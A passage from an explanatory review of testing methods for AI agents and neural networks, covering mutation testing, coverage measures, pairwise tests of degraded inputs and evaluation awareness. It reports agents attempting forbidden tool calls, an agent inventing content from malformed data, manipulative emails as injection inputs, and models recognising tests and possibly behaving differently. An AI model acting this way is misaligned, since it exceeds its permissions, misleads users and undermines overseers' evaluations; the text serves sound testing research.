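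The evidence for neural networks is newer. *TensorMutation* (2026) points out that researchers had carried the assumption over from ordinary software without testing it. Ahmed and colleagues tested it by comparing mutants with real faults from four public collections. They used probabilities instead of fixed sets because a network varies each time it is trained. Mutants made by changing the data or program before training resembled real faults significantly more than mutants made by altering a finished network. However, another study they cite found that altering the finished network took about 150 times less time.

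Nobody appears to have made this comparison for agents. Kahani and Bagherzadeh modelled their operators on faults in agent code and issue reports, and Yadav used published catalogues of agent failures. These sources make their mutants more plausible than arbitrary edits, but a test that catches a deleted instruction may still miss the effects of a model upgrade, which can change many behaviours at once.

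To test the link, researchers would need a collection of real regressions, with the versions of the agent from before and after each one. They could then check whether sets of tests with higher mutation scores detect more of the regressions. The sets should be the same size, because a larger set will usually have a higher mutation score and detect more regressions. Collecting the regressions would be difficult. Even for neural networks, researchers in one study could reproduce only about 3% of the faults that people had reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. For agents, a provider may also have withdrawn the model that the old version used.

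Testers can still learn from individual mutants in the meantime. The surviving bank-details mutant shows that a particular test is missing, even if a score of 3/4 turns out to predict little about real faults.

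## What a set of tests leaves unexamined

A mutant that survives every test reveals a gap, but only where somebody has planted a fault. Testers can look for gaps more broadly by measuring *coverage*, which is the share of items on a list that the tests exercise. The items can be lines of code, an agent's tools or kinds of degraded input. If O is the list and X the set of tests, coverage is

|{o ∈ O : at least one test in X exercises o}| / |O|.

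Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a tool that the agent never calls. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would catch faults, because a program can run a faulty line and still return the right answer, as the binary search for 25 showed.

A test reveals a wrong output only if its checker can detect it. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran two tests in which an airline agent's tools returned malformed data. A run passed if the agent called the tool, did not crash, and wrote a substantial reply without the raw error text. Both tests passed, although the agent sometimes made up plausible content from the malformed data.

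### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the measure that DeepTest used to choose its road images. It counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. If N is the set of neurons and T the set of inputs, neuron coverage is

|{n ∈ N : the output of n exceeds t for some input in T}| / |N|.

Line coverage is of little use here because almost any input runs all of a network's code. Neuron coverage varied much more. A full set of 10,000 handwritten digit images activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so plenty seemed left to test.

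Later experiments gave little reason to pursue neuron coverage. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks and found that raising coverage did not make them more robust. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020) generated tests to raise coverage, and these tests detected fewer defects and looked less natural. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, retrained networks on examples that raised coverage and on examples that did not, and found no significant difference in quality.

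*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early results looked good because the tools also searched for inputs that fool the network. That search probably found the faults.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. They show that a leading newer measure, based on how much neurons' outputs vary, lacks these properties. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

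*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) applied neuron coverage to language models and found that it differs between ordinary requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. That difference could help detect attacks, but it does not show that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Most testers of agents cannot see the model's neurons, so they have to count what they can observe from outside.

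### Agents, tools and handoffs

Kahani and Bagherzadeh identified 403 items for tests to exercise in the ten workflows from their mutation study: 49 agents, 65 permissions for an agent to use a tool, 41 handoffs between agents, and 248 tool calls that the workflows forbid.

A language model wrote a request meant to trigger each item without naming it. If the request failed, the model was given the result and tried again, up to five attempts in all. In one workflow, an agent was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language agent. The agent answered the first three requests itself. The fourth, for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, triggered the handoff.

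The tests exercised 45 of the 65 tool permissions (69%) and 31 of the 41 handoffs (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the figures above, from its results table, fit the total of 403. The tests often missed tools that the agents could reach only through several handoffs. However, 11 of the 20 missed permissions were in one workflow. Many of those 11 were handoffs that the software had listed as tools and could not call, so a low figure can reflect a mistake in the list.

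Agents attempted 23 of the 248 forbidden calls (9%), in six of the ten workflows. For example, a social-media agent asked for recent viral posts might try a web search it had no permission to make. The harness recorded and blocked these calls, so they did no damage.

Agents attempted 23 of the 248 forbidden calls (9%), but that rate depends heavily on one large workflow, which has 132 of the calls and only 6 of the attempts. In the other nine workflows, agents attempted 17 of 116 (15%). The 225 calls that no agent attempted are hard to interpret, because the agents may have resisted the requests or the requests may have been too weak to prompt the calls. The researchers also ran the experiment only once, with the small model gpt-4.1-mini. Still, each of the 23 attempts shows developers a specific weakness to fix.

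### Coverage in AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework calculates coverage from logs of an agent's runs. Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that at least one run called. If an agent has ten tools and the logs show calls to three of them, its tool coverage is 30%.

A state combines the agent's position in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation. Since the possible states are unlimited, the tester groups them into broader kinds. If the runs reach s kinds, state coverage is

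1 − e^(−s/λ),

where λ is the number of kinds the tester expects for such an agent. With 50 kinds observed, coverage is 63% if λ is 50 but only 39% if λ is 100, so the result depends heavily on an estimate.

Bhardwaj defines a path as the sequence of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay can estimate the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the runs show d distinct paths, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the estimated total is

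d + f₁² / (2f₂).

When many paths have appeared only once, the tests have probably missed many others. Suppose a tester observes 40 distinct paths, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, so the tests have covered about 77% (40/52) of the estimated total.

The 77% estimate assumes that the runs are independent, they come from the same mix of requests, and the set of possible paths is fixed. It also assumes that an unseen path is about as likely as one seen once. If many unseen paths are much rarer than that, the true number of paths is higher, so 77% is probably too high.

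Agents don't fit these assumptions well. One extra retry creates a new path, so the total number of paths may not be fixed. Testers also choose their requests instead of drawing them at random from real use. If no run included a manipulative web page, the estimate leaves out the paths that such a page might cause.

The estimate can also violate the requirement that adding tests never lowers coverage. If the next run takes a 41st path, f₁ rises to 13 and the estimated total to 55.1, so coverage drops to 74%. Bhardwaj acknowledges this. A developer who blocks releases whenever coverage falls would then block one because a test found a new path.

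Bhardwaj also says that higher coverage goes with finding more faults, but the experiments report no coverage figures, so they do not test this.

### Combinations of degraded sources

An agent may handle each degraded source on its own but fail when two are degraded at once. Suppose the invoice agent uses five sources, and each can be intact, missing, contradictory or manipulative. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or 10,240 runs if the tester repeats each one ten times.

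*Pairwise testing* covers every combination of states for any two sources. The five sources form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of states, for a total of 160. One test covers 10 of these, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. The following 16 are enough. Each column is one test, with I for intact, M for missing, C for contradictory and X for manipulative:

```
Order            I I I I M M M M C C C C X X X X
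Delivery notes   I M C X I M C X I M C X I M C X
Invoice          I M C X M I X C C X I M X C M I
Bank details     I C X M M X C I C I M X X M I C
Emails           I X M C M C I X C M X I X I C M
```

Here "contradictory" has to mean a conflict within one source, such as two delivery notes that give different quantities. A conflict between sources, such as the order and the invoice, would disappear in any test where one of them is missing.

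These tests include only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of states for three sources. If the agent pays for undelivered goods when an email urges it to, the tests will miss this fault. Only the second test combines missing delivery notes with manipulative emails, and the invoice is also missing there, so the agent has nothing to pay. Covering every combination of states for three sources would take at least 64 tests.

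Pairwise tests also leave out the sequence in which the sources arrive and the severity of each alteration. One degraded source can also keep the agent from reaching another. If the agent stops when it finds the order missing, it never reads the emails, so the tester should check the log before counting a pair as covered.

### Searching for useful relations

A tester also has to choose which metamorphic relations to check. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, automated this choice. They started with 240 relations for language models and allowed each test to combine up to four alterations of the text. Their genetic algorithms work roughly as follows:

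1. Create 100 random groups of relations.
2. Score each group by how often its tests expose a failure and how much text the model has to process.
3. Combine the better groups and make random changes to them.
4. Repeat from step 2 for up to 1,200 rounds.

Heavily garbled text would produce many apparent failures, so the researchers multiply the failure rate by the similarity between the original and altered text. In their example, a failure rate of 0.68 with a similarity of 0.11 gives a score of 0.07, while a failure rate of 0.33 with a similarity of 0.87 gives 0.29.

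All four algorithms tested beat random search on sentiment analysis and summarisation, with the older models Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing letters with digits, adding a random word and substituting synonyms repeatedly appeared in the best groups of alterations. The strongest algorithm took 13 to 19 hours for one search on the sentiment task, compared with 4 to 6 hours for the others.

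When a test combined changes that preserve meaning with changes that alter it, Hyun and colleagues had no firm rule for whether the output should stay the same. They judged this by how similar the texts were. That method would work badly for evidence, because changing a delivery from 100 units to 80 barely alters the text but should change the payment.

The search also favours relations that fail often. A relation that fails in one run in a thousand may score badly even if that failure sends money to a criminal. Testers can keep such relations whatever their score and use the search only to choose among the rest.

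### Faults outside the list

The coverage figure includes only the states the tester listed, so it cannot reveal a missing one. The 16 pairwise tests cover every pair of the four states, but none includes a genuine document that is out of date. If the tester adds "outdated" as a fifth state, pairwise coverage requires at least 25 tests.

Invented test documents tend to be tidier than real ones, and coverage doesn't measure this difference either. Testers can reduce it by starting with real documents and changing one fact at a time.

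Short tests can hide differences that matter in long tasks. Suppose one agent makes an uncorrected error in 1% of steps and another in 0.1%. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the agents succeed in 90% and 99% of ten-step tasks, but in 13% and 82% of 200-step tasks. Real agents can correct some errors and build on others, so testers need long runs to measure how they perform on long tasks. Bhardwaj lists agents with hundreds of steps among the cases that the AgentAssay experiments do not cover.

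### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%.

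The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so current models may do better still. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of nine models in which the score reached 95% on agent transcripts.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but models seldom mention on their own that a task might be a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models' written reasoning showed signs that they were treating a task as a test. For 11 of 15 models, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The rate averaged 2.7% when the experiment's cues were in the user's message and 0.9% when they were in a tool response. These rates may understate how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without writing it down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming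 in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

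Metamorphic tests can mislead when only the altered run looks artificial to the agent, for instance because it contains a crude injected instruction. The agent may then be unusually careful in that run alone, in which case the relation would hold in testing but fail in real use. If the agent treats both runs as tests, comparing them may still be informative. To check whether the altered runs stand out, a tester can remove any open sign of the alteration from the transcripts and ask a model to tell the source cases from the follow-up cases. If it can, the alterations probably need to be more realistic.

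### Comparing tests with real incidents

Incident logs record which degraded inputs an agent receives in use. The tester can sort past incidents by perturbation operator and look for any that no operator covers. Replaying the original documents is also worthwhile, because an operator can match an incident in name and still produce much easier cases.

Holding back recent incidents gives a rough estimate of the share of incidents that the tester didn't foresee. Suppose a tester writes the operators using incidents up to June, and 10 of the next 50 incidents match none of them. The estimate is then that about 20% of new incidents will be of an unforeseen kind, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%. It applies only while the agent's work and sources stay much the same.

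Bhardwaj points out that calculating coverage from stored logs requires no new runs, so a tester can use logs of ordinary runs to list the paths that occur in real use but in none of the tests. Real conversations can also serve as source cases. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. They found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's style still affected how much a transcript looked like a test. They therefore recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

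Incident logs contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and people can easily miss a plausible false answer. The tester should therefore also check a random sample of apparently successful runs against the original sources. Neither the incident logs nor the sampled runs will include an attack that nobody has tried yet.
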